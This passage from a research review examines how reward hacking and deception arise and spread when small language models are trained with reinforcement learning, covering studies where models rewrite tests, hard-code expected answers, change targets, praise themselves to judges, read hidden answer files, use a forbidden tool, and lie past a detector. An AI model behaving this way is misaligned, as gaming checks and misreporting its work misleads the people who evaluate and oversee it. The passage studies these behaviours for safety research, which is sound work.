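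The examples also influenced which cheat the models learned. The seeded 7B model almost always rewrote the test, one of the cheats o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned without examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach. A developer who removed one of these cheats from the training data could still miss the other.

Training on the puzzles also changed how the models solved HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that simply returned the tests' answers rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning.

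The puzzle environment had never rewarded programs of this kind, so the increase counts against premise 2. Studies by Denison et al. and MacDiarmid et al. found similar transfer. But a few per cent of the original models' passing solutions already showed the behaviour, so training made an existing behaviour more common. A language model classified the HumanEval solutions, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial, so the exact HumanEval figures are less reliable than those for the puzzles.

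### When cheating takes over

If cheating grows from what the starting model already samples, a higher starting rate should presumably make cheating common sooner. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested this with 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The model could cheat in one environment by writing the function meant to test its solution, and in the other by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. Honest solutions and successful cheats earned the same reward. The paper defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were cheats.

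A model that cheated more before training could take much longer to reach the halfway point than one that cheated less, so the starting rate did not determine the onset. The same starting model also reached that point at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts. The onset varied even between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the median onset of five others, the average error was 23.5%.

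Cheating began at an earlier training step with more rollouts per problem, as expected, since a larger group is more likely to contain a rare cheat. But Deng and colleagues measured onset in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many samples as a step with 16. The earlier onset therefore doesn't show that cheating began after fewer samples.

The order of the problems also mattered. Cheating took over earlier when training began with easy problems, perhaps because this left the difficult ones for the end, where few honest solutions competed with the cheats. Onset came 96.6% later, on average, under four orders that the researchers designed to delay cheating than under four ordinary ones. The learning rate probably mattered even more. In a setting with less than half the usual rate, the simulated and real median onsets agreed exactly. Runs that never reach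 the halfway point are counted as reaching it at the last step, so the agreement suggests that cheating seldom took over in that setting.

To predict the onset, Deng and colleagues built a small simulator of training. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a cheat and anything else. If S_t stands for these probabilities at step t and B_t for the answers sampled in that step, the simplified rule is

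S_{t+1} ∝ α(B_t) ⊙ S_t + β(B_t),

where ⊙ multiplies each probability by its own factor. The α term strengthens or weakens tendencies that already exist. If the probability of cheating on a problem is zero, this term leaves it at zero, as premise 2 requires. The β term can raise it from zero, and it can do so on one problem because of a cheat that training rewarded on another. The two terms correspond fairly closely to amplification and transfer.

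The program that Deng and colleagues actually ran is slightly different, and the difference helps to explain why the starting rate matters so little. It tracks how far training has moved the log-odds of cheating from their starting value. If we leave out momentum and the learning-rate schedule, this shift, Δ, begins at zero and changes at each step by

AΔ + b.

At first, AΔ is zero, so only b contributes to the shift. After that, the shift compounds. Suppose, as an invented example, that A and b are both 0.01 at every step and that cheating competes with just one alternative. A cheat that starts at one in 1,000 reaches even odds after about 210 steps, and one that starts at one in a million takes about 270. Without compounding, they would take about 690 and 1,380 steps. If the compounding is this strong, a cheat that is a thousand times rarer therefore takes less than a third longer to reach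 even odds.

The example exaggerates, because A and b depend on the sampled answers. If no rollout on any problem contains a cheat, cheating contributes no signal of its own. The simulator also replaces starting probabilities of zero with a small positive number, so it never models a behaviour emerging from zero probability. When Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and applied it to eight unseen settings of the larger one, its average error for the median onset was 11.3%. This result shows that the simulator describes growth and spread well, but not that training can discover a cheat the model would never sample.

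In the second environment, most answers that passed only the visible examples were ordinary wrong solutions. Clear hard-coding was much less common, but it eventually dominated training. This may be because a hard-coded solution passes the visible examples every time, whereas an ordinary wrong one passes only by luck. It would likewise be a mistake to worry only about the coding assistant's most frequent misleading habit when a rarer one fools the evaluator more reliably.

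### Flaws that accompany good work

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why some flaws take over sooner. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on answers that a larger language model scored against written criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a certain format or self-praise. The training task didn't call for these features, so the model had to come across the bonus by itself.

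Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues compared these onsets with how strongly the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. They measured this with an odds ratio, the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Exploitation began at steps 91, 68 and 116 in the three runs with ratios of 0.91, 1.02 and 1.09. It began at step 301 in the run with a ratio of 0.86, and at steps 460 and 478 in the runs with ratios of 0.57 and 0.53.

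This is probably because the bonus adds to whatever advantage or disadvantage the feature already has. Suppose that answers with the feature would otherwise score 0.1 above average. With the bonus, their advantage is about 0.6. If they would otherwise score 0.3 below average, the same bonus gives them an advantage of 0.2, so training reinforces the feature a third as strongly. Even before the bonus has had much effect, the ordinary reward for good work makes the feature more common in the first case and less common in the second.

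This suggests that some misleading reports will emerge earlier in training than others. If the coding assistant tends to overstate its success after careful repairs that mostly worked, rewarding those repairs will also reinforce the overstatement. Invented results will be reinforced less if they tend to follow careless work, because that work earns less reward. With only six runs, though, this effect is hard to separate from the frequency of each feature, because a feature that seldom accompanies good work may also be rare overall.

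Two of the eight combinations that Wang and colleagues tried never led to exploitation. The model did not learn to add blessings on an instruction-following dataset or to use the favoured format on a medical one. They tentatively suggest that this is because these features are rare in those settings. If they are right, these two runs are direct examples of an exploration bottleneck, since the reward was available throughout and the model did not find it.

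The model could produce the blessings, succeeding 98.7% of the time when the researchers asked for them in a separate test, but it did not tend to add them unasked. The favoured format was harder, with a success rate of 66% on request, and the model exploited it more slowly even on the dataset where it did find the bonus.

These features are only a loose stand-in for deception, because most of them don't leave the judge with a false belief. Self-praise comes closest, since an answer that declares its own excellence could mislead a judge about its quality. Other researchers had already reported self-praise in models trained against real judges. It also started late, at step 478 on the instruction-following dataset.

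### Exploration within an episode

A model can also search for a cheat when it is not being trained. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave already trained models text games to play and a simulated file system that contained planted shortcuts. In one experiment, three models played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and could remember the earlier games. The solution was in a hidden file. The models often needed several games to find and use it, and after that they almost always used it again.

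No weights changed during these games, so the experiment doesn't show reinforcement. It is relevant because a long episode gives the model several chances to find a strategy before the evaluator scores anything. Suppose the coding assistant has a 2% chance in each task of finding a way around the tests, and then uses it in every later task of the same session. In sessions of ten tasks, the assistant would find a way around the tests in about 18% of sessions and use it in about 10% of all tasks, while an audit that tested it on single tasks would find a rate of 2%.

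The model may have cheated repeatedly without having learned to prefer cheating. Once the file's location is in its context, the model can use the file again without searching for it. A model that was more inclined to cheat from the start would also repeat the cheating often.

Across the full set of games, 12 recent models took a shortcut in 17.2% of episodes on average, with a range from 8.5% to 28.5%. They did so more often when the games were harder, and less often, though still sometimes, when explicitly told not to cheat. If a developer trained one of these models further in such an environment, it would already sample shortcuts that the training could reinforce. But the models had already been through reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these rates whether the tendency first appeared during that training or was already present and became stronger. Many of the shortcuts, such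 as reading a file that contains the answer, also aren't deceptive.

### The same models in different experiments

Several of these experiments used the same models, so comparing them can show how far an outcome depends on the model alone. The first figure in the table for Cundy and Gleave comes from the original model, before fine-tuning. For the seeded puzzles, it comes from the fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning.

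| Model | Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lying, with a detector that caught 57% of lies | 22% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cheating on seeded puzzles | near 0 | near 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Deception in role-play | 69.0% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Using the forbidden tool | 0.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cheating on seeded puzzles | near 0 | over 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | Deception in role-play | 80.9% | 76.7% |
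| Qwen3-4B | Using the forbidden tool | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Cheating on seeded puzzles | near 0 | under 20% |

Llama-3.1-8B resisted cheating on the puzzles even after it had seen examples, but under GRPO it lied more readily than almost any other model in these studies. A developer who had taken its behaviour on the puzzles as evidence of honesty would have been wrong. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, learned to cheat almost completely while its deception in role-play fell. The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to isolate a cause, but the results make it unlikely that each model has a single level of resistance to misbehaviour. They are also the best reason not to treat rates of reward hacking as rates of deception.

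The strongest evidence for the sampling bottleneck comes from comparisons in which a reward was available but training did not find it. These include the six models that never cheated on the puzzles, the clean-data control and the two unexploited bonuses. The runs were limited, and none of them shows that a longer run would also have failed. The evidence against the bottleneck is mostly that training on some problems affects behaviour on others. Models trained on puzzles hard-coded answers to unrelated problems, and the simulator required a term for effects across problems. Both findings contradict the claim that an update does not change unsampled behaviour, but neither involves a behaviour that was clearly absent at the start.

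Measurement errors could change some of these conclusions. Using the forbidden tool leaves a record, so its starting rate is reliable. A language model judged deception in the role-play and in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, and agreed with people 93% and 91% of the time, respectively. That is accurate enough for rates of 22% or 69%, but not for rare behaviour. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, a model that deceives once in 1,000 answers will appear to do so about 11 times. Such errors could make a strategy that the model discovered during training look like one that training only amplified.

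Missed cases make a behavior look rarer than it is. In their second environment, Deng and colleagues counted an answer as a cheat only if it passed every visible example and none of the other tests, so a partly hard-coded solution did not count. Cundy and Gleave's definition also leaves out evasive answers that contradict nothing. If a detector misses half of all cases, finding none in 1,000 samples is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%, twice the usual bound.

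All the models these researchers trained had eight billion parameters or fewer, far below the size of leading models. Larger models may produce more strategies and carry them out more convincingly, which would make reinforcement learning more likely to sample deception that it can reinforce. But they may also solve more tasks honestly and have less to hide. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size between one and eight billion parameters.

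Researchers also placed most of the loopholes where the model would easily find them. The forbidden tool was available in every episode, the test file was in the prompt, and Cundy and Gleave's training data contained the lies. Real evaluators have weaknesses that nobody has pointed out to the model, so models would probably take longer to find them during training than these experiments suggest. Wang and colleagues hid their bonuses, which is more realistic, and a quarter of them went undiscovered.

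The records that Deng and colleagues kept come closest to what a test of discovery would need. Before training, they sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems from a model that nobody had shown how to cheat. They could rank the problems by how often the model cheated, so some cheating must have been present from the start. But there may also be problems on which it never cheated in all 1,024 attempts. If it began to cheat on those only after training had rewarded cheating on others, researchers could use the same data to estimate how much of the eventual rise in cheating came from problems on which the model had not cheated in the samples taken before training.
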